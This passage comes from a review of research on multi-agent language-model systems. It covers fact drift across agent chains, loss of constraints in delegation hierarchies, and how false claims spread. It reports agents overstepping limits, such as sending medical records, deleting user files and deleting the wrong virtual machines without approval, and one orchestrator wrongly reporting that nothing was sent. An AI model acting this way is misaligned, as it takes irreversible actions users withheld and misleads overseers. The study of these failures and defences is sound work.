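If s is between −1 and 1, running such chains end to end leads toward an attractor at I/(1 − s), with strength 1 − s. For example, if I = 300 characters and s = 0.4, the attractor is at 500 characters. A text of 1,000 characters would shrink to 700 after one 50-step chain and to 580 after two.

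Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. The pull was strongest when agents continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero, but the spread of positive and negative texts stayed largely the same under rephrasing. The direction of change could depend on the model. Texts grew shorter with GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3 but longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral. Testing only one step could also be misleading. In one task, Mistral's output was less toxic than the small Llama model's after the first step, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic.

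These are mostly properties of style, and a text can keep its tone and length while every fact in it changes. The attractor positions are also extrapolated from a fitted line, although the researchers found by visual comparison that estimates from the first ten steps agreed with the texts at step 50.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models preserve facts through repeated translation. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both small and now out of date, translated English documents into another language and back 100 times, using 150 documents from each of three collections. A stronger model broke each result into individual claims and checked them against the original. One document, translated through Thai, began as a report that a lorry driver was fined because his load of slabs had fallen off on a bend and written off a passing car. In the tenth-round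 version, a bus received the fine, and in the hundredth, a small car received compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

On news articles, factuality fell much faster through Thai than through French. With Llama, the average slope of the factuality score was −0.018 through Thai and −0.004 through French. With Mistral, the slopes were −0.038 and −0.007. These figures are useful for comparison but can't be a constant loss per round, since a score between 0 and 1 cannot fall by 0.038 a hundred times. The decline was uneven in the more complex chains. When two models took turns with four intermediate languages, factuality fell to 0.054 by the tenth round and then only slightly further, to 0.04, by the hundredth.

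The loss of facts also depended on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. In French chains with Llama, factuality kept falling at a temperature of 1, but at a temperature near zero it dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. A designer could therefore make the chain level off while using the same small model. Prompts that told the model not to add, omit or change any detail also preserved more of the facts.

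### Experiments from 2026

In 2026, Geng and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, had models rephrase the first sentence of each of 450 documents 50 times in a row. Most of the models were again old and small. When the model always chose its most likely next word, the chains soon reached a fixed sentence or a short loop. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Choosing words randomly produced many more variants before anything repeated. Switching between GPT-4o-mini and the much newer DeepSeek V4 Flash also gave more variety, but some sentences still came back. A loop between near-synonyms is harmless, but the experiment counted exact repetitions, so its results don't distinguish harmless loops from mistakes that persist.

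Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and a longer text. They wrote a 195-word news article about a library renovation and marked 26 pieces of information in it, such as names, amounts, percentages, quotes and expressions of doubt. They then passed the article through a chain of 100 agents, each told to "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." They ran the chain 100 times. On average, 8.8 of the 26 pieces survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 hops, after which the number stayed at about nine. The text shrank to around 50 words.

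A last agent then rewrote the result for a human reader. The average rose from 8.7 pieces to 8.8, so this step restored almost nothing. The data-processing inequality implies that rewriting can't recover lost details such as a vote of 6 to 3, which nobody could guess from the rest of the article.

The paper's second experiment fits the idea of a pull toward expectations more closely. Ten texts made the same claims about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of confidence, from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the texts' average scores initially spanned 4.81 points. After 100 hops they spanned only 0.60 points, around 4.4. Cautious texts became more assertive, by up to 1.78 points, and overconfident ones became less so, by up to 2.60. A claim can therefore become more or less assertive along a chain, depending on whether it starts below or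 above the model's usual level of assertiveness.

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, got a very different result for facts. Zeng passed work briefs of twelve facts each through six agents in a row, and each agent had to reissue the complete brief. The study compared free prose, prose with an instruction to keep every fact exact, and three structured formats. With a strong commercial model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six hops in every format. Most of the small loss happened when the first agent put the brief into the required format. Giving each agent an extra question to answer about the brief made the messages 24–53% longer but changed accuracy by less than two percentage points.

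The difference in chain length, six hops versus 100, doesn't explain the contrast, since many kinds of detail in the library article had half-lives of only one to three hops. The instructions probably matter more. An agent told to "share the important parts" has a reason to drop something at every hop, while an agent told to "reissue everything" does not. Zeng makes a similar distinction when discussing a study by Ao and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. According to Zeng, such collapses require either a weak model or stages that transform the content instead of copying it. Many real agents transform what they receive, for example by turning a request into a plan, so the near-perfect copying in this experiment is a best case.

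Zeng also tested whether agents would correct an error, using a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. After the third hop, Zeng replaced one person's name in the brief with a plausible wrong one. Three hops later, the wrong name was still there in 83–100% of the chains, depending on the format. Nothing else in the brief pointed to the right name, so the agents had no way to correct it. The error didn't noticeably spread to neighbouring facts.

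### How much depends on the instructions

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) includes a replication that examines the effect of instructions. The paper is mainly a critique of simulations that use language models to study human society. It reviewed 576 such studies and found that 91.1% broke at least one of six rules for a valid design. One rule is that the instructions shouldn't steer agents toward the result being studied.

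The researchers reran a 2025 telephone game by Liu and colleagues, who had told 15 agents to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". In the rerun, they kept that phrase in one version, removed it in another and asked for inaccuracy in a third. Similarity to the original message fell significantly faster without the phrase. The accuracy in the earlier experiment therefore came partly from the instruction.

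They also report that chains without any instruction about accuracy did not differ significantly from chains instructed to be inaccurate. This is weaker evidence because the P value was 0.079, close to the usual threshold, and the estimated difference was larger than the one for removing the accuracy phrase, though much less precise. The experiment doesn't establish that a model given no instruction about accuracy distorts a message as badly as one told to be inaccurate.

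The critique also objects that the agents in Perez and colleagues' study merely paraphrase and have no memory in which to absorb information as people do. That is a fair objection when such chains are used to model human rumours. It matters less for agent systems, and the critique exempts studies concerned only with how a group of machines behaves. Developers write their agents' instructions anyway, so it is useful to know that one phrase can slow the drift. Between the first and sixth hops, Zeng's weak model lost 21.8 percentage points of the facts in free prose, but 14.5 when instructed to keep every fact exact.

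### Which model fits which results

The constant-loss formula fits that last case surprisingly well. With the precise instruction, the weak model had 96.2% of the facts after one hop and 81.7% after six, a loss of about 3.2% per hop. This is close to the 3% that Darapaneni and colleagues chose as an illustration, though surely by coincidence. But when the same model had to write the brief as JSON, a structured data format with fixed field names, it lost 20% of the facts at the first hop and only another 4.7 percentage points over the next five. The long translation chains at high temperature also kept losing facts, but not at a constant rate.

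In the library article, the loss stopped with about a third of the content intact. This resembles the repair model, but repair is an unlikely explanation because Ghafouri and Ferrara found hardly any recovery. The pieces of information differed in how fragile they were, which alone can produce such a curve. The table converts each item's half-life, the number of hops after which half the chains had lost it, into a loss per hop.

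| Type of information | Half-life in hops | Implied loss per hop |
|---|---|---|
| Places, organisations, sums of money, quantities | Over 100 | Under 0.7% |
| Vote counts, dates, people's names | 7–57 | 1–9% |
| Percentages, claims, quotes, durations, expressions of doubt | 1–3 | 21–50% |

The fragile details disappear within a few hops, leaving almost only durable ones, so the total levels off even though no agent has repaired anything. Another reason may be that a 50-word message contains little that an agent would consider unimportant. A single value of ε would hide this pattern, and it would be most misleading for expressions of doubt, which are among the first details to disappear.

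Strong models that copy a complete brief show an extreme form of the same pattern. They lose a little at the first handoff and almost nothing after that. Delegation experiments have found a similar pattern for constraints, most of which disappear at the first handoff.

A pull toward a fixed point fits the changes in tone, length and expressed certainty, because texts approached the same value from both sides, which simple loss can't explain. It is less clear whether the fixed point is the model's prior, as in the theorem, because none of these experiments measured the prior separately.

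Real repair seems to require access to the source, and the best evidence for this comes from Liu's text games. Chains of eight players improved because each life added new evidence, but after eight lives they only matched a single agent after about four. Liu then let each writer consult the full record of earlier lives while keeping the 300-character limit on the note. For the two stronger of three models, this recovered most of the loss, including 70–82% in the games where the loss was largest. The share of the rules stated in GPT-6.1 Sol's notes rose from 24% to 47%. Asking the writers to record evidence, revise the previous note or keep a structured ledger made little difference, because none of these restored what earlier notes had left out.

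One chain can also follow several patterns at once. In a third experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara passed a balanced text with three views of data privacy along a chain. The number of views fell from three to about one in the first 20 hops, then levelled off. The share of the text made up of terms such as "framework" and "key principles" rose gradually over all 100 hops, from 3.4% to 5.9%. Someone who counted only the views would have wrongly concluded that the drift had stopped early.

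## How delegation through layers leads to actions the user withheld

In the chains described so far, agents mostly passed on information. In a hierarchy, they also assign work, and the agents at the bottom can use tools to make payments or send out medical records. Those agents may be several handoffs away from the one that read the user's request.

### The request at the top, the tools at the bottom

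The largest hierarchy in *MasDrift*, the benchmark that includes a vendor-payment task, has 15 agents. The orchestrator at the top reads the request and briefs two intermediate orchestrators. Each of these briefs two more orchestrators, and each of those briefs two workers. The eight workers have the tools, but three handoffs separate them from the user's words. In a peer network, where any agent can pass the task to any other, the first agent has both the request and the tools, so it can do much of the work before another agent has to rely on its account.

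The benchmark's rule for delegation is that an agent may copy the authority it received or narrow it, but may not widen it. If P₀ is the set of actions the user's request permits, and Pᵢ is the set still permitted after i handoffs, each set has to lie within the one before it:

Pᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Pᵢ ⊆ … ⊆ P₀.

In the payment example, P₀ includes reading the invoices and preparing the payments. The orchestrator may narrow this for the checker, which only needs to read. The checker breaks the rule by writing "approved" in its note, which gives the payment worker a permission that neither the orchestrator nor the checker had. Only the user can add a permission, so agents can't create one by finishing the preparations, agreeing that everything is ready, or doing what someone in their role would normally do next.

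### Unauthorised actions in 600 office tasks

*MasDrift* consists of 600 routine tasks in simulated workplaces, covering eight areas that include finance, personnel and health care. Nobody attacks the system or asks for anything harmful. Each task has about four required steps and about three reserved actions, which the user wants to approve first. The agents have tools for both, along with a few irrelevant ones. For instance, an agent asked to draft a referral letter also has the tool to fax it. Nearly all the reserved actions are irreversible.

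The researchers compared nine structures. These were a single agent, peer networks of two, four and eight agents, hierarchies with one, two and three levels of orchestrators, and versions of the four-agent network and the two-level hierarchy in which the agents had specialised roles. Five of the six model configurations used one model for every agent, and the sixth mixed two. Including repeats with two defences, the paper counts 90,000 runs. (The token totals in its appendix fit only 200 tasks per condition for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the real number is probably somewhat lower.)

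Software used fixed rules to check whether a reserved action had taken effect, so the main result doesn't rely on an AI judge. The table gives averages over the five single-model configurations, run without defences.

| Structure | Agents | Tool calls per run | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 6 | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Two peers | 2 | 10 | 87.0% | 0.8% |
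| Four peers | 4 | 10 | 86.3% | 0.8% |
| Eight peers | 8 | 10 | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| One-level hierarchy | 3 | 15 | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two-level hierarchy | 7 | 33 | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three-level hierarchy | 15 | 69 | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Agents in the four hierarchies carried out a reserved action in an average of 11.7% of tasks, compared with 0.7% in peer networks. The number of agents doesn't explain the difference, because networks of eight peers carried out reserved actions no more often than networks of two.

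Hierarchies also completed more tasks, but the gain shrank with depth while unauthorised actions kept rising. Going from one level to two raised completion by 4.2 percentage points and unauthorised actions by 9.0 points. Adding a third level raised completion by only 0.4 points and unauthorised actions by another 8.1 points. Agents that overstepped often did so repeatedly. In the three-level hierarchy with Qwen3.7 Plus, they made between four and five reserved calls per affected task.

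Specialised roles didn't reduce unauthorised actions. One of the four workers in the specialised two-level hierarchy had the job of checking the work against the task's constraints, yet the rate was 12.6%, slightly higher than in the ordinary version.

Peer networks were not safer in every respect. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, sensitive information reached someone not permitted to see it in 9.5–18.0% of tasks in peer networks and 8.0–12.7% in hierarchies.

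### Most losses happen at the first handoff

To find where constraints were lost, the researchers had another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, compare the user's original constraint with each handoff in the traces. It recorded a constraint loss if the constraint was weakened or missing for an agent that went on to act, and noted the first handoff where this happened.

Across all the multi-agent structures, 88.2% of the losses occurred at the first handoff. In the three-level hierarchies, 71.9% occurred at the first handoff, 7.4% at the second and 20.7% later. If every handoff had been equally risky, the losses would have been spread more evenly. The three-level team with the most losses lost the constraint in 67.5% of tasks, and with three equally risky handoffs, the first would have accounted for only about 46% of that team's losses.

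Constraint loss also didn't rise steadily with depth. In teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 63.5% with one level, 37.0% with two and 50.5% with three. *MasDrift* concludes that extra levels mainly add agents that can act after a constraint has already been lost. If the top orchestrator leaves "send nothing" out of its briefs, two workers lack the constraint in the smallest hierarchy and eight in the largest, and each tries to finish the job.

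The pattern may not hold equally for every model. Teams led by GPT-5.6 Sol account for 2,974 of the 3,950 losses, so the average mostly reflects them. In DeepSeek V4 Flash teams, only 52.7% of losses came at the first handoff and 44.5% at the second.

### A strong orchestrator with weaker workers

The mixed configuration puts GPT-5.6 Sol at the top and GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller and cheaper model, in every other position. Companies have a financial reason to build such teams, since the expensive model only has to plan. The table gives averages over the four hierarchies.

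| Team | Constraint loss | Unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| Sol throughout | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| Sol at the top, Nano below | 50.9% | 24.9% |
| Nano throughout | 1.7% | 9.4% |

Sol's briefs often lost the user's constraint, but Sol workers still rarely took the forbidden step. Nano workers took it much more often, and more often under a Sol orchestrator than under a Nano one, so the orchestrator matters as well as the worker. A company that tested Sol alone would have seen unauthorised actions in 1% of tasks and could have concluded that Sol was safe to use as an orchestrator.

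In one run, a heart specialist wanted a consultation note drafted for signature before it went back to the referring doctor. Sol's brief, about 1,700 characters long, included an instruction to mark the note for signature but no prohibition on sending it. Three Nano workers each sent the note, released it to the patient portal and filed it in an external record system.

Weak workers acting on Sol's incomplete briefs can't be the whole explanation. In the one-level hierarchy, where Sol briefs the Nano workers directly, the judge recorded a constraint loss in 57.0% of tasks, but workers took unauthorised actions in only 2.7%, less often than in the corresponding all-Nano team. With a layer of Nano orchestrators between Sol and the workers, recorded losses fell to 37.5% while unauthorised actions rose to 32.0%.

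The intermediate orchestrators may cause some of these failures themselves. In another run, a school had asked for a child's immunisation record, and a nurse was to review it before anything left the clinic. Sol's briefs included this condition, but one Nano orchestrator passed on an empty message, and both workers below it sent the record to the school. The other orchestrator received the condition, and its branch stopped at the draft and asked the user. Sol nevertheless reported, "Nothing has been sent to Maplewood Elementary." The software uses whatever an agent wrote immediately before the handoff as the message, so an agent that writes nothing first passes on nothing. This failure is much cruder than a subtle change of wording. If it were common, though, the judge should have recorded more losses in the two-level hierarchy than in the one-level one.

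### What the recorded losses leave unexplained

Recorded losses of constraints can explain only a small share of the unauthorised actions. In the three-level hierarchy with Qwen3.7 Plus, agents took unauthorised actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the judge found a lost constraint in only 1.3%. Even if every recorded loss led to an unauthorised action, 96% of the affected tasks would have no recorded loss. Across the four single-model configurations other than Sol, the three-level averages are 24.5% and 3.6%, so at least 85% of the affected tasks had no recorded loss.

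The judge found 83.3% of the losses that human labelers identified in 132 test runs. Correcting for the losses it missed raises Qwen's loss rate only from 1.3% to about 1.6%. To explain the gap for hierarchies, the judge would have had to perform far worse on the three-level Qwen runs than on the test runs. The appendix also lists 733 losses for Qwen, while the published rates imply about 55, and this discrepancy is unexplained. But the extra losses seem to be in the peer networks, so they wouldn't explain the gap either.

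The prompts are another possible cause. The researchers told workers in hierarchies to complete their briefs "end-to-end" and use all relevant tools, and told orchestrators to call any tool that was still useful before finishing. Peers received no comparable instructions. Every brief in a hierarchy also had to include a heading for the user's limits, which may be why the judge found so few lost limits with most models. A worker could have had both the user's limit and an instruction to finish everything in its context.

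Agents in the three-level hierarchy also made about eleven times as many tool calls as a single agent. If each call were as risky as a single agent's, the extra calls would raise the share of tasks with an unauthorised action from 0.4% to roughly 5%, about a quarter of the observed 19.8%. The risk per call may well be higher late in a run, because the reserved tools make up a large part of what is left to use once the required steps are complete. A clearer test would use the same prompts in every structure and give some workers the user's original message along with their briefs.

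### Agents that overstep without delegating

Agents also exceed their authority when they work alone. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. In one example, an agent has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact record it needs. It could also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the email.

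The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks took an unauthorised step in 43–61% of runs. For 86% of the tasks, the researchers observed at least one successful run without such a step, so those tasks didn't require one. The rates varied by less than two percentage points between repeated rounds.

These numbers are much higher than the 0.4% for single agents in *MasDrift*, but the two studies measure different things. Cao and colleagues built tasks that tempted models to take shortcuts, keeping only those where test models did so in at least two of eight trial runs. The limits in these tasks were mostly unwritten professional norms, whereas in *MasDrift* the user explicitly said what not to do. The most common breach in Cao and colleagues' study was reading more data than the task required.

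The two results are compatible if capable agents usually respect an explicit limit but otherwise take whatever seems useful. A worker whose brief no longer includes the limit would then behave much like the agents in the second study. This is an inference, and it can't explain the many cases where the judge found the limit intact.

Both studies also suggest that agents overstep more when they get more done. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the models that completed the fewest tasks also had the lowest rates of unauthorised steps. Separating planning from execution cut Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's rate of unauthorised steps from 61% to 8%, but the success rate among its compliant runs fell from 94% to 23%. In *MasDrift*, deep hierarchies completed the most tasks and overstepped the most.

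### The Codex file deletions of July 2026

*MasDrift* gives a real incident as an example of lost authority. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 Sol, which has an "ultra" mode that delegates work to other models (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). Soon afterwards, investor Matt Shumer reported that the model had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, and software engineer Bruno Lemos reported losing an entire production database (Slashdot, *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*). According to *MasDrift*, the user in the first case had asked Codex to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the home directory.

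OpenAI gave a narrower explanation. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, as saying that the deletions most commonly happened when Codex had full access to the computer and ran without automatic review or a sandbox, which confines an agent to a limited area. The model tried to point $HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal files, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

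The statement doesn't mention a subagent or a lost instruction, so it doesn't confirm that delegation caused the deletions. An agent working alone could make the same error. The users had given Codex the technical ability to delete everything, but none had asked it to. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI said the deletions were extremely rare but shouldn't happen even without the sandbox, and that it was adding safeguards. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported a fix in August.

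An earlier case shows more clearly how an agent can widen its own authority. A user asked Sol to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, and later admitted that unsaved work on one of them might be gone. OpenAI describes the case in its system card, a published safety report on the model, and the Chinese news report *大模型安全拉响警报* (李, 2026) retells it.

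### Checking each call or passing a policy down

*MasDrift* tests two defences that limit what agents can do, regardless of what their briefs contain. Both start with a separate model that reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes a rule for each tool. Each rule states what the tool may be used on and whether the agents may use it now, only after approval, or never. For the vendor payments, agents may draft the batch now but issue payments only after approval. They may never search the policy manual, because the task doesn't require it.

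When an agent tries to use a tool, the defence gives the call two scores:

- **Scope:** 0 if the call matches the rule, 1 if this is unclear, and 2 if the call goes beyond it.
- **Stage:** 0 for "now", 1 for "after approval", and 2 for "never".

The higher score decides the outcome. The call goes ahead at 0, needs the user's confirmation at 1, and fails at 2.

The first defence, Source, keeps this policy outside the team and checks every call against it. The second, Chain, passes the policy from agent to agent. At each handoff, a model may tighten the rules for the next agent, but ordinary code prevents it from loosening them. The table gives averages over the eight multi-agent structures.

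| Team | Unauthorised: none / Source / Chain | Completed: none / Source / Chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% / 5.1% / 0.0% | 94.0% / 94.7% / 87.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% / 3.1% / 0.0% | 94.9% / 93.0% / 65.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% / 2.0% / 0.0% | 90.1% / 91.2% / 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% / 5.2% / 0.2% | 84.5% / 80.4% / 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% | 94.7% / 93.5% / 86.7% |
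| Sol with Nano | 12.5% / 2.0% / 0.0% | 94.2% / 89.7% / 57.9% |

Chain prevented nearly all unauthorised actions, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that a task required. The model that tightens the rules is given the subtask but not the user's request, so it can't always predict what agents further down will need. No later agent can loosen a rule, so one that is too strict stays in place, and workers are left without permission to do what the user asked for.

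Source reduced completion by only 1.6 percentage points on average. It increased token use by 6.6–19.3%, compared with 16.2–42.0% for Chain. Most of the remaining unauthorised actions were an artefact of the experiment, in which a stand-in for the user approved every request for confirmation. When the researchers replayed the records with every request refused, the rate fell to 0.1% or less for all six teams. Completion fell by at most a further 1.1 points for five teams and by a further 5.8 for Sol. Real users would approve some requests and refuse others. They would see few, since Source required confirmation on only 1.1–2.7% of calls.

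The researchers also added the policy to the agents' prompts, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the check from that of a reminder. In both teams led by Sol, recorded constraint losses fell from about 45% to about 1% under Source. The cause of many unauthorised actions is unclear, but the check is still useful because it stops a reserved call whether or not the worker received the constraint.

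### The case for keeping constraints outside the conversation

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, make a general argument for this kind of design. They use the term "constraint drift" for the loss of a safety constraint's operational force as a system works. By their definition, a constraint has this force if it meets four conditions:

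- It is available at the point where the agent acts.
- It is attached to the authority under which the agent acts.
- Something can check the action's actual effect against it.
- The record later shows why the action was allowed.

Under this definition, a constraint can drift even when every brief includes it, if nothing checks the tool calls against it. The definition covers the unauthorised actions for which *MasDrift*'s judge found no loss of a constraint, but it doesn't explain why the workers took them.

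They argue that existing safeguards each control one part of the process, such as the final answer, a single tool call or an access right, so the constraint can be lost between these parts. Their main example is a coding team with rules about a private repository. The final patch works and the closing message looks fine, but along the way one agent put a secret key into an internal message, permission to inspect files became permission to edit them, and a failing test disappeared during clean-up.

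One proposal is to store each constraint as a signed record with its scope, expiry date, version and a condition that software can test. Before any critical action, the system would check the current records, the agent's delegated authority and the evidence for the action, then log the decision in a form that nobody can secretly alter. The proposal includes a proof that any critical action that goes ahead has passed all these checks. The proof assumes that every such action goes through the system and that the software condition correctly captures each constraint.

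The second assumption is easy to meet for "send nothing before I approve", because the system can lock the payment tool until the approval arrives. It is much harder to meet for a request to be discreet, and the paper acknowledges that software can't perfectly capture every human norm. *MasDrift*'s results support checking actions against a central record. They give less support to another part of the proposal, in which each agent inherits limited permissions from the agent above it. Chain worked similarly, and its inherited limits blocked much of the work users had asked for.

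## How one false claim spreads through a network of agents

In a mesh, or any team with a shared conversation, agents read and reuse each other's statements. A claim can therefore reach the same agent by several routes, or return to the agent that first made it. One minor mistake can grow this way into a false consensus, in which most agents keep relying on the same false claim.

### How a mistake becomes a premise

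Suppose the vendor-payment team works in a shared chat. The checker writes that all fourteen invoices are approved. The orchestrator copies this into a status update, and a bookkeeping agent enters it in the payment schedule. The payment worker now finds three records that agree, but the second and third add no evidence because both come from the checker's note.

As an illustration, suppose the worker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the manager has given approval, and a report of approval is three times as likely if she has as if she hasn't. One report raises the probability to 75%. Three independent reports would raise it to 96%, but three copies of one report should leave it at 75%. The worker can tell these cases apart only if the messages show where the claim came from.

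*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same process in general terms. Agents take each other's output as premises, repetition reinforces it, and unchecked claims are stored for later use. Agents can also agree on a mistake without copying one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents built on the same model tend to make the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

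Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, traced how far such copies travel. In their experiment, five agents had each seen some of an object's moves and had to work out together where it ended up. Two had seen the last move. When both reported it honestly, most of the group found the right place in 72.5% of runs. When one of them gave a false account, this fell to 14.2%. By the third round of discussion, agents that drew only on the false account were on average 2.66 steps from the original testimony, with many citing an agent that had cited another. The average was 1.33 steps for agents that drew only on the true account.

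In every version, the false account presented the wrong location as more recent than the right one, so an agent that believed both witnesses would sensibly have chosen the wrong location. The result therefore doesn't show that false claims generally spread more easily than true ones.

### A model of the spread

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model of contagion to agent teams. The model follows a single false claim, small enough to check on its own, such as one about which version of a software library a project needs. An agent has adopted the claim if its output implies the claim, or if its conclusion or action depends on it. Mentioning the claim to reject it doesn't count. By this definition, the payment worker adopts "approved" when it pays, even if it never repeats the word.

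Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. The average over all agents, S(t), is the claim's coverage. The researchers call the result a false consensus if coverage exceeds a chosen threshold and stays above it for a set number of rounds. From one round to the next,

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))fᵢ(t).

The first term covers the case in which the agent already holds the claim and keeps it. δ (delta) is the chance that it drops the claim in a given round, whether through self-correction, forgetting or an outside check. The second term covers the case in which the agent doesn't yet hold the claim and picks it up from others, which happens with probability

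fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t)).

Here aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 if it doesn't. β (beta) is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round. Each bracket is the probability that agent j does not pass the claim to agent i. The product (∏) of these probabilities is the chance that no agent does, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one does. Every additional source makes adoption more likely, even if the sources all copied one another, so repetition has the same effect as independent confirmation in this model.

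### Five agents and one mistake

In a hypothetical mesh of five agents, with β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, one agent starts out believing a false claim. Each of the other four has a 0.37 probability of adopting the claim in the first round.

In the second round, each of these four agents can pick up the claim from the original agent, which still holds it with probability 0.975, or from any of the other three, which hold it with probability 0.37. The chance that none of them passes it on is

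(1 − 0.37 × 0.975) × (1 − 0.37 × 0.37)³ ≈ 0.41,

so fᵢ is about 0.59. The new probability is 0.975 × 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.59, or about 0.73. If only the original agent could pass on the claim, it would be 0.59, and the difference comes from repetition by the others.

| Round | Original agent | Each other agent | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 78% |
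| 3 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 96% |

Coverage levels off at about 97%, where the few agents that drop the claim balance those that pick it up again.

### When a small error grows

While the claim is still rare, the product in fᵢ is close to a simple sum, and the equations for all agents combine into

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]s(t).

A is the table of all the aᵢⱼ, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. How fast the claim grows depends on the spectral radius of A, written ρ(A). This is the size of the table's largest eigenvalue, and it measures how strongly the links multiply something that circulates through them. In a mesh it equals the number of other agents that each agent reads. The claim's probability changes by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round, so it grows if

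βρ(A) > δ.

In the example, βρ(A) is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, far above 0.025, and a rare claim would become about 2.5 times as common each round. Even if every agent dropped the claim after one round (δ = 1), it would still become 1.48 times as common each round, because other agents would already have picked it up. In this model, agents in such a mesh can't stop the spread just by correcting themselves afterwards. They would have to adopt the claim less readily or read fewer of each other's messages.

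### How well the model fits

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from teams of five agents that ran for five rounds, with 20 runs per topology. The values of ρ(A) below follow from the links in each team.

| Topology | β | δ | ρ(A) | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92.0% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98.2% |

Individual agents were least likely to pass the claim on in the mesh, but each agent could get it from four others, so it still reached close to 100% of them.

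The close match between the fitted and observed curves is weaker support than it seems, because there were two adjustable numbers for only four predicted points per topology. The "claim" was also a random codeword, neither true nor false, so no agent had a reason to reject it. The very low values of δ are therefore weak evidence of how often agents correct mistakes.

The researchers also fitted the model to logs of teams working with actual false claims. Its typical error on these logs was about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 or 4 for the codewords.

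### Three weaknesses in six frameworks

Another experiment used six common software frameworks for building agent teams. LangChain and MetaGPT ran as chains, LangGraph and CrewAI as stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL as meshes. The researchers gave one agent in each team a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, then looked for three weaknesses.

The first was amplification. With five frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and with LangChain an average of 89.2% did. Some of these teams included a reviewer, but the notice still spread. However, it was part of the first agent's standing instructions, which agents normally treat as authoritative, so the test measures how far a claim spreads once an agent has accepted it, not how often agents accept a mistake. When the researchers planted errors in ordinary messages, plainly worded ones mostly died out, while more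 official-sounding ones usually spread.

Hubs were another weak point. When the error started with the manager of a star network, all agents adopted it. When it started with a worker, coverage reached only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. A single β for every link cannot account for this gap. At the star's fitted value of 0.67, a worker's mistake would reach the hub within two rounds in 89% of cases and then spread to everyone. Perhaps agents are more likely to accept a manager's directive than a worker's report. In LangGraph the supervisor also decides which worker acts next, so a worker's mistake may never come up.

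The researchers call the third weakness consensus inertia, meaning that a false consensus becomes harder to correct over time. Their evidence is thin. When they intervened at steps 2, 4 and 6, they counted 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated work, respectively. More contaminated work will almost inevitably have built up by the time of a later intervention, so these counts don't measure whether the agents resist correction.

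Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*. One agent promoted an invented claim to five others, which could also search a small simulated web and publish articles there. With two small models, the researchers removed the promoter halfway through a ten-round run, and acceptance among the remaining agents changed by less than one percentage point. The spread model also predicts this, since a claim that most agents hold can persist without its original source.

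Yan and colleagues found a similar effect with GPT-5.5. When the key witness left before the discussion without testifying, a majority of the remaining agents reached the right answer in 77.5% of runs. When it left behind a false account, a majority did so in only 30.8%.

But a false consensus can be weakened, and the way a correction reaches the agents evidently matters a good deal. In another of Yu and colleagues' tests, publishing refutations lowered acceptance of the false claim from 84.4% to 57.1%, and sending a correction to every agent lowered it to 27.8%.

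### Where the model breaks down

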